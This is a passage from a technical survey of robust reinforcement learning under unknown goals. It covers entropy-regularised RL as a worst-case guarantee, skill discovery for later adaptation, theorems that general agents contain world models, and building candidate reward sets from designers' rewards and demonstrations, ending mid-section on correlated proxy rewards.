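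### The worst-case theorem

In their 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine prove that for every policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)=\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\log q(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $q$ can be any policy. The right-hand side is the worst return of $\pi$ over all reward functions of the form $r(s,a)-\log q(a\mid s)$.

The proof treats $q$ as a forecast of the agent's next action. The quantity $-\log q(a)$ is the *log loss*, a standard penalty for a forecaster who gave probability $q(a)$ to what then happened. It is 0 for a certain and correct forecast, 0.69 for a forecast of 50%, and 4.6 for a forecast of 1%. Here the adversary pays this penalty to the agent on top of the original reward, so it wants its forecasts to be accurate. In any one state its average payment is

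$$-\sum_a\pi(a)\log q(a)=H(\pi)+\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is never negative and is zero only if $q=\pi$. The adversary therefore does best by forecasting the agent's true probabilities, and its loss is then exactly the entropy. Summing these losses over the episode gives the theorem.

### Two arms worth 2 and 1

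Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the theorem with a two-armed bandit whose first arm gives a reward of 2 and whose second gives 1. The best policy picks each arm with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so it picks the first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e)\approx0.73$. Its guaranteed return over the set is $\log(e^2+e)\approx2.31$.

| Chance of picking the first arm | Return under the original reward | Entropy | Worst return over the set |
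|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 2.19 |

If the agent always picks the first arm, the adversary forecasts that arm with certainty and adds nothing to the agent's reward. Against the best policy, the adversary gives the first arm a probability of 0.73. The reward is then $2-\log 0.73$ for the first arm and $1-\log 0.27$ for the second. Both are about 2.31, so the agent can't gain by changing its probabilities.

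The guarantee applies to the random policy, but Eysenbach and Levine note that many papers train a random policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it. In the bandit, the guarantee would fall to 2 if the agent always took its most likely action.

They also tested the theorem on ten bandits with five arms each, drawing each arm's mean reward from a standard normal distribution. As in their search experiment, the maximum-entropy agent learned from the noisy rewards of the arms it pulled. Its worst return over the protected set converged to the best possible value. Fictitious play failed with the same information and was competitive only when it was also given the rewards of the arms it had not pulled. The test favours the entropy method, which has an exact formula for the best policy against this set.

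### Which rewards are in the set

The designer's list of candidate goals appears nowhere in the theorem. The original reward and the definition of entropy determine the protected set.

Another oddity is that every reward in the set is at least as high as the original for every action, since $-\log q$ is never negative. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that these rewards are individually "easier" than the original. In the bandit, the original reward is not in the set, because the adversary cannot give both arms probability 1. The guarantee of 2.31 therefore doesn't apply to the original reward, and the policy earns only 1.73 on it.

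Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, remove much of this oddness by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for diverging from a reference policy. If the reference policy is uniform, the penalty lowers the objective by a constant and leaves the best policy unchanged. In the bandit the constant is $\log 2$, so the guarantee becomes 1.62, and the set now contains the original reward. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action $a$. With $n$ actions, the protected rewards in a single choice are those with

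$$\frac1n\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}\le 1.$$

Eysenbach and Levine concluded, to their surprise, that a higher weight on entropy protects against a smaller set of reward functions. This version also reverses that conclusion, because under the new definition a higher weight enlarges the set.

Under this formula, the adversary can lower the reward for an action only by less than $\alpha\log n$, and to lower one reward it must raise another. With two arms and $\alpha=1$, it can lower the first arm's reward from 2 to just above 1.31, but only by raising the second arm's reward enormously.

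Suppose the designer trains the robot on goal A in the corridor without the waiting point, where room A gives a reward of 1 and room B gives 0. Goal B swaps the two rewards, so $\Delta$ is 1 for room A and −1 for room B. The average of $e^{1/\alpha}$ and $e^{-1/\alpha}$ is above 1 for every $\alpha$, so goal B stays outside the protected set whatever the weight on randomness. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) generalise the formula by giving the adversary an extra budget and subtracting it from the guarantee. With $\alpha=1$, a budget of 0.43 is enough to include goal B, and the guarantee is then 0.19. The robot goes to room B 27% of the time, so its average reward under goal B is 0.27, which is slightly above the guarantee but below the 0.5 that a coin toss would guarantee.

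The waiting point shows more clearly how random behaviour differs from true hedging. Suppose the designer trains the robot on the mean rewards of 0.9 for A, 0.6 for waiting and 0.1 for B, with an entropy bonus at full weight. If the goal is B, the robot's return is 0.41, while always waiting earns 0.6. A higher weight pushes the robot towards choosing evenly among the three places, which earns 0.53, so no weight reaches 0.6. The best hedge here is deterministic, but an agent with an entropy bonus keeps some probability on every action.

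A large protected set may also be less varied than its size suggests, because it can include many of the equivalent rewards that *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* merges.

### Fitting the set to the designer's goals

A designer can avoid the mismatch by training with a different reward. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any candidate set, some reward makes the maximum-entropy policy a maximin policy. That reward is $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is a maximin policy, so the designer has to find $\pi^*$ before computing the reward.

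They also propose an approximation that doesn't require the answer in advance. It looks for a training reward $r^*$ whose protected set contains every candidate reward $r'$, which requires

$$\sum_a e^{\,r^*(s,a)-r'(s,a)}\le 1\quad\text{in every state } s \text{ and for every candidate } r'.$$

Any policy's maximum-entropy score under $r^*$ is then a lower bound on its worst return over the candidates. The method alternates between improving $r^*$ and improving the policy to maximize this bound. On ten bandits, each with five arms and five candidate rewards, it reached an average of 91% of the best possible worst-case return. Choosing arms uniformly at random reached 60%. Planning as if every arm had its lowest candidate reward reached 56%, because the arms don't all have their lowest reward under the same candidate.

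In the corridor, the best bound leads to the right policies. Without the waiting point, the robot tosses a coin, although the bound is only 0.38 and the true guarantee is 0.5. With the waiting point, $r^*$ makes both rooms so unattractive that the robot always waits, and the bound is exactly 0.6. Entropy training can therefore hedge between the designer's candidates, but the hedging comes from the choice of $r^*$, which depends on all of those candidates.

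### What the 2021 paper adds

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extends the reward result and adds one about transitions. In the reward result, the adversary can see which states the policy visits. Its changes are limited only on average over those states, so it can make large changes in a few places and small ones elsewhere.

The result about transitions needs more conditions. Rewards must be positive everywhere, the transitions must have finite entropy, and the designer must train on a pessimistic version of the reward:

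$$\bar r(s,a,s')=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+H(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and the last term measures how unpredictable the next state is. The maximum-entropy score under $\bar r$ then gives a lower bound on the policy's return under the original reward $r$, for any transitions sufficiently close to the training ones. The logarithm penalises low rewards heavily, and a reward of 0 is not allowed, so a goal that pays 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere doesn't qualify as it stands. The last term requires some knowledge of the transitions, unless the noise is the same everywhere and the designer can ignore it.

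When states and actions are discrete, the amount of change the bound allows is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so the bound is not empty. But the allowed changes are unusual. In the paper's worked example, where the training transitions have Gaussian noise, the adversary can push the agent to one side only if it also makes the noise larger. Eysenbach and Levine say the method may not be robust to the sets of transitions that other researchers normally use.

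Their experiments suggest that the practical benefit comes from learning several ways to do a task. In a simulated pushing task, a standard agent always used the same route and almost always hit an obstacle that the researchers added after training, while the maximum-entropy agent used many routes and often got past it. In a peg-insertion task, the researchers searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small, only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded at 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded at larger displacements. In another test, the researchers moved the puck in the middle of an episode, and only the agent with the highest weight on entropy was robust to larger disturbances.

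Their evidence about rewards is weaker. On four simulated control tasks, standard and maximum-entropy agents both earned high ordinary returns, but only the maximum-entropy agents did well under the worst reward in the set. That reward is $r-\log\pi$, and its expected total is the return plus the entropy. The researchers therefore scored both kinds of agent on a quantity that only the maximum-entropy agents had been trained to maximise.

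Randomness can also interfere with learning the task. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) report in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that the entropy bonus can steer training away from a good policy on control tasks that need precise, nearly deterministic behaviour, causing failures where algorithms without the bonus succeed.

### Random actions and varied destinations

An agent can choose its actions quite randomly and still end up in much the same places. If room B is ten moves away and the robot makes each necessary move with probability 0.27, it completes all ten in a row about twice in a million attempts. To protect against a different goal state, the agent has to vary where it goes.

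The method that Lee and colleagues tested in the hallways, *state marginal matching*, targets this directly. The designer specifies a target distribution $p^*(s)$ over states, and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[\log p^*(s)-\log\rho_\pi(s)\big],$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. The best possible score is 0, which the agent reaches if its visits match the target exactly. With a uniform target, the agent simply maximises the entropy of its visits. Lee and colleagues write this as a game in which the opponent fits a model $q(s)$ to the agent's visits and pays $-\log q(s)$. The game is the same as in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, except that the adversary forecasts where the agent will be instead of what it will do next.

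This explains why state marginal matching explored far more of the hallways than soft actor-critic did. With three hallways, it explored all three, while soft actor-critic explored one. Lee and colleagues also removed parts of a variant of their method to see which mattered, and found that the state-entropy term was especially important.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of a hidden goal. A simulated robot arm first learned to explore a table with a block on it. The researchers then chose a target position for the block and hid it from the agent. The agent found the target 20% more often than the next best exploration method, and needed only a quarter as many episodes to match that method's success. When the researchers set a target distribution in which the block spent more time on the left half of the table, the agent came about twice as close to that distribution as soft actor-critic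 did, but no method matched it.

### A worst-case theorem for visited states

State marginal matching has no task of its own. Ashlag and colleagues study agents that earn an ordinary reward plus a bonus for the entropy of their state visits. They prove a theorem of the same form as the one for actions. Let $d(s)$ be the share of time spent in state $s$, $N$ the number of states, $\varepsilon$ the adversary's budget, and $\Delta(s)$ the amount by which the adversary lowers the agent's average reward in state $s$. The worst return is

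$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\alpha\big(H(d)-\log N\big)-\varepsilon,\qquad\text{over all changes with}\quad \frac1N\sum_s e^{\Delta(s)/\alpha}\le e^{\varepsilon/\alpha}.$$

The worst-case adversary lowers the reward most in the states the agent visits most. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the adversary can lower each state's reward by at most $\varepsilon$. As $\alpha$ grows, only the average change over all states has to stay within $\varepsilon$, so the adversary can remove a large reward from one state if it adds enough elsewhere. Moving the goal from one state to another is one such change, and its average is zero.

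The guaranteed return can still be very small. Suppose there are 100 states, the agent can divide its time among them as it likes, and time at the goal state earns 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, the agent spends 60% of its time at the original goal and 0.4% in each other state. If the goal moves, its return falls from 0.6 to 0.004. The theorem covers every such move once the budget reaches about 0.18, but the guaranteed return is then less than 0.001. The agent does better if it only has to find the new goal once, because it eventually reaches every state.

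Ashlag and colleagues measured that kind of success in a grid world. They trained agents on an empty grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, using the strongest entropy bonus that reduced ordinary performance by less than 5%. At test time they moved the goal to a random place. Agents with an action-entropy bonus succeeded more often than agents with no bonus, and adding state entropy brought a larger gain, particularly when the new goal was far from the old one. State entropy also helped most when a large wall blocked part of the grid, but action entropy alone did slightly better when small obstacles were scattered over the whole grid. The state-entropy agents also had some action entropy to keep training stable, so the experiments compare the two combined with action entropy alone.

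The theory gives only a lower bound for changes in the transitions. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no bonus that depends only on the policy and the training transitions can exactly equal the loss from worst-case transitions. If every state gives the same reward, changing the transitions causes no loss, so the bonus would have to be zero for every policy.

An entropy bonus can also make bad outcomes worse, as measured by conditional value at risk. Suppose one action gives a certain return and another has almost the same average return but a small chance of disaster. An agent without the bonus takes the safe action because its average is slightly higher. An agent with the bonus chooses almost evenly between them, and the disaster can be arbitrarily large.

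State entropy is also hard to estimate. In a state space with $D$ dimensions, the error of the usual estimate shrinks with the number of sampled episodes $n$ as $n^{-1/D}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for return or action entropy. If the agent estimates its state entropy from a single episode, it can raise the estimate by always taking the longest route to the goal, but this makes its behaviour more predictable. In the pushing task, agents that used only a few episodes per estimate could be less robust than agents trained with action entropy alone. Their performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a designer would notice the problem only by testing them in altered environments.

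## Preparing an agent before its goal is known

A designer can sometimes let an agent train in its environment without a reward before anyone knows the goal. Later the agent either receives the goal or has to discover it by trial and error. Because it can change its policy once it knows more, it needs a starting point from which it can quickly reach a good policy for whichever goal turns up, rather than a single policy that does acceptably under every candidate.

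An agent can be prepared for the average goal or the worst one. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) takes the average-goal approach. It studies agents that turn a newly revealed reward function into a short code and then run a policy already trained for that code, and it proposes training them to minimize expected loss under a prior over reward functions. In 2018, Gupta and colleagues instead looked for the preparation with the lowest worst-case regret.

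### Practice goals that the agent proposes itself

*Meta-learning* trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Someone usually has to write those tasks by hand, and the agent may adapt badly if the real task is unlike them. Gupta and colleagues let the agent generate its own practice tasks, assuming that only the reward will change between practice and use.

Their argument starts from the result that uniform search gives a memoryless agent the shortest worst-case wait. An agent that practises finding goals drawn uniformly at random will learn this search, so the designer only needs a way to draw goals uniformly. That is hard in a large environment, where nobody has a list of the states the agent can reach.

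Their solution is to give the agent a random label $z$, called a *skill*, and train it to behave so that its final state $s_T$ reveals which label it had. The *mutual information* between the two measures how well this works:

$$I(s_T;z)=H(s_T)-H(s_T\mid z).$$

The first term is highest when the agent ends up in every state equally often, and the second is zero when each label always leads to the same state. If both are possible at once, maximising the mutual information achieves both, and drawing a label at random is then the same as drawing a goal uniformly. In the corridor with the waiting point, three equally likely labels that lead to three different places give a mutual information of $\log 3\approx1.10$. If two of the labels lead to A and the third to B, it is 0.64.

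The proof assumes deterministic transitions. Suppose the robot can only aim for A or B, and the door to B sticks eight times in nine, leaving the robot outside. The final state still shows which room the robot aimed for, so the mutual information is highest when it aims for each equally often. But it then gets into B in only one episode in eighteen, so the goals it proposes are far from uniform.

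In practice, Gupta and colleagues generated the tasks with DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), which trains a second network to predict which skill the agent is using from the states it visits, and rewards the agent when the prediction is right. These rewards became the practice tasks for MAML, a standard meta-learning algorithm that searches for starting network weights that let the agent learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. This differs from the theory because DIAYN uses all the states the agent visits, not just the last one, and because its 20 or 50 skills could cover only a small fraction of the possible goals.

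The researchers tested the method on a point moving in a plane, a simulated "half-cheetah" that had to run at given speeds, and a simulated ant that had to reach given positions. On all three, the self-prepared agent learned new tasks faster than an agent starting from scratch or one trained beforehand to seek novelty. Agents that had practised on handwritten tasks learned faster at first. The self-prepared agent soon caught up with them on the point and half-cheetah tasks, but not on the ant task. Practising on handwritten tasks of the wrong kind often gave worse results than practising on tasks the agent had made itself.

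Practice tasks based on a network with random settings also helped on the point and ant tasks, so some of the benefit came simply from practising in the environment. The reported results are averages over 20 test tasks, so they don't show whether preparation improved the worst case, which the theory addresses.

More recent methods choose practice goals by how hard they are. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) introduces ULEE, in which the agent gets several episodes to work out a goal it hasn't been told. ULEE measures a goal's difficulty by the agent's failure rate in the last few of those episodes, after it has had time to adapt. An adversary searches for difficult goals. The candidates all come from states the adversary has reached, so none is impossible, but many may be too hard for the agent to learn from. The training procedure then picks at random among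 those of intermediate difficulty. The agent bases its actions on everything it has seen so far, so the limits on memoryless search don't apply to it.

Pappalardo tested ULEE on small grid worlds with hidden rules, using combinations of goals, rules and objects that the agent had not trained on. The ULEE agent explored and adapted better than agents that learned from scratch or prepared with DIAYN. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) similarly trains a generator to propose skills on which the agent has high regret.

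The right preparation also depends on what counts as reaching a goal. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, compare three definitions: visiting the goal as often as possible, being there at an exact time, and getting there before a deadline. These can require different policies. An agent that has to cross a river, for example, might take a slow but safe bridge if it has time, and otherwise risk a jump that rarely succeeds. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that each definition has its own matching measure of skill diversity, so no single measure is best for all three. The proof by Gupta and colleagues uses the exact-time definition, so a designer who expects deadlines should consider a different measure.

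### The geometry of achievable behaviour

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ask how well a set of learned skills can prepare an agent for an unknown reward. They describe each policy by its normalized occupancy measure, which gives the share of time the policy spends in each state. Because the shares add up to 1, each policy in a three-state problem is a point in a triangle whose corners represent spending all the time in one state.

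The environment may rule out some of these points. The rest form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and no dents. It has no dents because an agent can choose between any two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode, and varying the weight gives every point on the line between their two points.

If the reward depends only on the state, the return is linear in these shares of time, so every such reward function has an optimal policy at a corner, or *vertex*, of the polytope. Each vertex is also optimal for some reward function. Hedging policies need not be at a vertex. In the corridor without the waiting point, for example, the polytope is a line segment from "always A" to "always B", and the maximin policy is its midpoint.

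Now suppose the agent starts with occupancy measure $\rho$, learns the reward function $r$, and moves to a new occupancy measure $\rho^*$. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost of adapting as the remaining regret plus the KL divergence between the new behaviour and the old:

$$C(\rho,r)=\min_{\rho^*\in\mathcal C}\Big[\max_{\rho^+\in\mathcal C}\mathbb E_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb E_{\rho^*}[r]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big].$$

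Here $\mathcal C$ is the polytope and $\rho^+$ is the best behaviour for the revealed reward. A skill-learning algorithm gives each policy $z$ a probability $p(z)$, and its skills are the policies with a positive probability. The theorem is

$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal C}\ \max_{r}\ C(\rho,r)=\max_{p(z)} I(s;z),$$

and the best starting point is the average occupancy measure of the skills that maximise the mutual information. In other words, if an adversary chooses the reward after seeing where the agent starts, the average of the learned skills keeps the worst cost of adapting as low as possible.

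Once the reward is revealed, the agent can always move all the way to the best policy for it. Its regret is then zero, so the sum of regret and divergence is at most the divergence to the furthest point of the polytope. The adversary can make the sum essentially that large by choosing the furthest point $\rho^+$ and setting the reward to $\log\rho^+(s)-\log\rho(s)$. The best starting point is therefore the one with the smallest divergence to its furthest point. A classic result in information theory shows that maximising mutual information finds this starting point.

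In the corridor with two rooms, the best start is a coin toss between them, which keeps the penalty for adapting to at most $\log2\approx0.69$. If the robot instead starts by going to A 90% of the time, the penalty could be nearly $\log10\approx2.30$ when the goal turns out to be B and the stakes are high. With the waiting point added, the best start is an even split among all three places. Always waiting is the best hedge for a robot that never learns its goal, but it is a very bad start for one that will, because the divergence to any policy that visits a room is infinite.

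The definition of cost idealises learning by assuming that the agent can change its occupancy measure directly, in one exact step, without gathering data or working out which changes to its network would produce that behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model "somewhat unrealistic". They also treat every skill as a separate policy, whereas in practice skills share one network.

The same paper shows that the skills don't cover every optimal policy. The skills that maximise mutual information are all at vertices and have the same divergence from their average. Each new skill adds another condition on that average, so an environment with $|S|$ states allows at most $|S|$ distinct skills, unless extra vertices happen to have exactly the same divergence. But the polytope can have up to $|A|^{|S|}$ vertices, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, there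 are at most ten skills for as many as 1,048,576 vertices. An agent that only picks its best skill once it learns the reward will therefore do worse than it could under many reward functions.

Adding more labels doesn't help, because the extra skills are duplicates. Including actions in the mutual information didn't help in the paper's example either. The skills covered three of the six vertices with or without actions. Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that finds all the vertices.

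### What competence at many goals requires

An agent that doesn't know its goal also doesn't know which parts of the environment to learn about. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study how much regret this can add when an adversary sets a new goal before every episode. If the adversary fixes all the goals in advance, they add no regret. If it chooses them after seeing the agent's data, then in the hardest environments with $S$ states even the best agent has about $S^{1/4}$ times as much regret as it would with a fixed goal. An agent that ignores what past goals reveal about the environment has about $\sqrt S$ times as much. With 10,000 states, these factors are 10 and 100.

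Bayes-UCBVI explores only where uncertainty affects the current goal. An adversary can pick goals for which Bayes-UCBVI's data are misleading, so the method's regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. An agent that may face any goal has to explore in a way that doesn't depend on the goal.

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), proves that broad competence requires knowledge of the environment. The theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals but are told which one to pursue, so they don't need to hedge. For example, a robot that is told whether to go to A or B has no reason to compromise between them.

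The theorem covers goals made up of sequences of sub-goals, and choices between such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can compute an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

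$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof constructs goals that force the agent to bet on how often an action succeeds. Suppose a move to the right succeeds 70% of the time because the wheels sometimes slip. With its first action, the robot must bet on either at most $k$ successes in 50 tries or more than $k$. As $k$ increases, a competent robot switches from betting on more than $k$ to betting on at most $k$ when $k$ is around 35, which shows that the move succeeds about 70% of the time. These goals have a depth of 101, and with $\delta=0.1$, the error in the estimated success rate is at most 0.07.

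The agent may still treat a rare transition as impossible, because the same bound is 1.5 percentage points for a transition with a probability of 1%. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes need not contain any model of its environment. Their theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent that doesn't act randomly.

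In the experiments, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

Work in 2026 has removed several of these assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent with low average regret over a suitable set of test goals must contain a model, even if it acts randomly. Both average-case and worst-case training can therefore produce one. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies agents' knowledge one transition at a time, because general agents aren't equally good at everything.

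*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and can't see the whole state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The extension works partly because the goals refer to true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying environment.

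When the agent knows its goal but not which environment it is in, it needs memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) considers environments that require different actions in the same state. For example, the robot might work in two hospitals where a junction looks the same, but the pharmacy is to the left in one and to the right in the other. If the robot performs nearly optimally in both, its memory at the junction must differ between the two hospitals.

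A designer who wants to hedge could combine a recovered model with a list of candidate goals and use the linear programme to compute a maximin or minimax-regret policy. But the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the model's information, not that the agent plans with it or would hedge if the designer stopped telling it the goal.

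## Building the candidate set from designers, demonstrations and feedback

A maximin policy guarantees a return only under the goals in its candidate set. So far the designer has listed those goals, as with rooms A and B. In practice, a designer usually starts with less direct evidence, such as a reward function that may contain mistakes, recordings of an expert at work, or people's ratings of what the agent produces. This evidence rules out some goals, and the agent's caution depends on how many remain.

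### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the designer's reward function. A designer typically tries a reward function in a few training environments and keeps it if the behaviour looks right. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those environments, but poor evidence about anything absent from them.

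In their example, a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. The designer thinks about dirt paths and grass but forgets about lava. Since the training environment contains no lava, a reward function that ignores lava and one that penalises it heavily lead to the same behaviour there. A robot that takes the written reward literally may later drive through lava.

To make this precise, let the reward for a trajectory $\xi$ be $w\cdot\phi(\xi)$, where the features $\phi$ might count the steps on each kind of terrain and the weights $w$ give the value of each step. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature counts of an agent that follows them in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write weights that lead to good behaviour in training, as judged by the true weights $w^*$:

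$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

A high $\beta$ means that the designer rarely makes mistakes, and at $\beta=0$ the written reward carries no information. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights:

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward function that the designer could have written. No trajectory in training touches lava, so the lava count is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every term of $Z(w)$, and the likelihood doesn't depend on the lava weight. The robot learns how the designer trades off dirt against grass, but if the lava weight is independent of the other weights under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior.

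Calculating $Z(w)$ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have written. One approximation uses a random sample of these reward functions. Another sums over trajectories instead, which turns the problem into standard learning from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward and treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

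The posterior alone does not make the robot cautious, because an average-goal policy depends only on the mean reward. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, the mean weight on it is zero and the robot has no reason to go around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose return under the worst of them is highest. If half of the plausible weights on lava are negative, a sample of ten will contain no negative weight only about once in a thousand times.

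They tested this on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the easier version, the robot had a feature that identified lava but no evidence about that feature's weight. In the harder version, it saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In both versions it avoided lava better than a robot that followed the written reward literally. It did less well when the designer trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and targets and attached rewards to the classifier's labels. The classifier had never seen lava and was likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The robot's inference was also harder, because it had to use rewards defined on the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned on the labels.

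The same method helps when two features coincide in training but differ later. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test maps some cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The written reward used one of the sensors, but a reward that used the other would have worked equally well in training. A robot that plans for the worst of these rewards goes to the target that both sensors detect.

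### What the worst case is measured against

The results depended heavily on two details of the planner. One was whether the adversary picks a single reward function for the whole trajectory or a new one at every step. The step-by-step version was substantially more robust in the tests, even though a hidden goal corresponds to a single reward function and Regan and Boutilier had warned that choosing again at each step gives the adversary too much power.

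Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this happened because the planner had only a limited sample of weights. When the planner takes the worst case over a whole trajectory, a single set of weights must penalise every unfamiliar terrain. With five such terrains, each with an even chance of a negative weight, only one sample in 32 does so. When the planner takes the worst case at each step, different samples can penalise different terrains. The extra pessimism therefore made up for a crude approximation of the posterior, and a planner with better samples might not need it.

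The other detail was the zero point of the rewards. Suppose the planner has sampled two reward functions and must choose between two actions:

| Encoding | Action 1 under the two rewards | Action 2 under the two rewards | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 5 and 3 | 2 and 4 | Action 1 |
| Features shifted so that action 2 has all zeros | 3 and −1 | 0 and 0 | Action 2 |

The shift subtracts 2 from the reward of each action under the first reward function and 4 under the second. The actions keep the same ranking under each function, but the maximin choice changes. The same weakness appeared earlier, when an unconditional bonus under goal B sent the maximin robot to room A. Minimax regret chooses action 1 in both rows, as does an equally weighted average.

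A maximin planner therefore needs a common reference point for all the candidates. If the starting state is worth zero under every candidate, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If the average behaviour from training is worth zero, the robot tends to look for the kind of route it would have taken in training. A third option subtracts a measure of how much reward each candidate makes available, much as regret subtracts the best possible return. The training behaviour worked best as a reference point in these tests, probably because the training and test maps were similar. It might work badly in an environment with no route like the ones in training.

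### Rewards under which an expert does well

A designer who can show the task more easily than describe it can build the set from demonstrations. In the maximin method of Huang and colleagues, the candidates are all the reward functions under which an expert's policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return. If $\mu_E$ is the expert's expected feature count and $\mu$ that of any other achievable policy, the condition is

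$$w\cdot\mu_E\ \ge\ w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every achievable }\mu.$$

There is no posterior here. A reward function that barely passes the test has as much influence as one that fits the expert perfectly.

In Huang and colleagues' two-route example, described earlier, the maximin policy prefers the bottom route, which earns 90 under both reward functions, to the expert's top route, which earns 100 under the first and 70 under the second. The expert falls 20 short under the second function, so the set includes that function only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 20. Huang and colleagues set it to 25. The policy would still prefer the bottom route if they trusted the expert more and chose a smaller $\varepsilon$, because the set also contains mixtures of the two reward functions. With $\varepsilon=5$, the set still includes an even mixture, under which the top route earns 85 and the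 bottom route earns 90.

*Apprenticeship learning*, an older approach to demonstrations, is a method for finding a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every basic reward function. Here it takes the top route, because it in effect measures returns relative to the expert's. The bottom route then scores −10 and +20, and its worst score is below the expert's zero. Minimax regret gives a third answer, taking the top route one time in three, with a largest regret of 6.7. The choice between these depends on why the designer trusts the expert. If the expert chose the top route because the first reward function is the true one, the designer should copy it. The bottom route makes sense if the expert may have made a mistake that lowers the return by 20.

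Taken literally, the condition also admits a reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy, including the expert's, is optimal for it. With this function in the candidate set, the guaranteed return can never be above zero. To get an informative guarantee, the designer must also fix the scale of the rewards.

Demonstrations from several experts can shrink the set, even if they worked in different environments, as long as the same weights apply in all of them. Huang and colleagues showed this with a cart that balances a pole. They placed an unexplained block on each side of the track. One expert had practised with only the left block present and kept to the right. After seeing only this expert, the agent stayed in a narrow band between the blocks, because the demonstration left open whether the right block was also harmful. A second expert had practised with only the right block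 present and also moved to the right. With both demonstrations, the agent used a wider stretch of track that extended further to the right.

They also ran a variant of the lava test. An expert gave demonstrations on a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain, and the agent had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that also had a fifth. The agent avoided the fifth terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert.

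### Written rewards that correlate with the true one

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds the candidate set from an assumed correlation $r$ between the designer's written reward, called the proxy, and the true reward. Following a definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, it measures this correlation over the states and actions visited by a *reference policy* that already behaves acceptably. The set contains every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and a given mean and standard deviation over those states and actions. It places no limits on the reward elsewhere.

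Rescale the written reward so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let $g$ be the average rescaled reward that a new policy earns. Let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's visiting frequencies are from the reference policy's:

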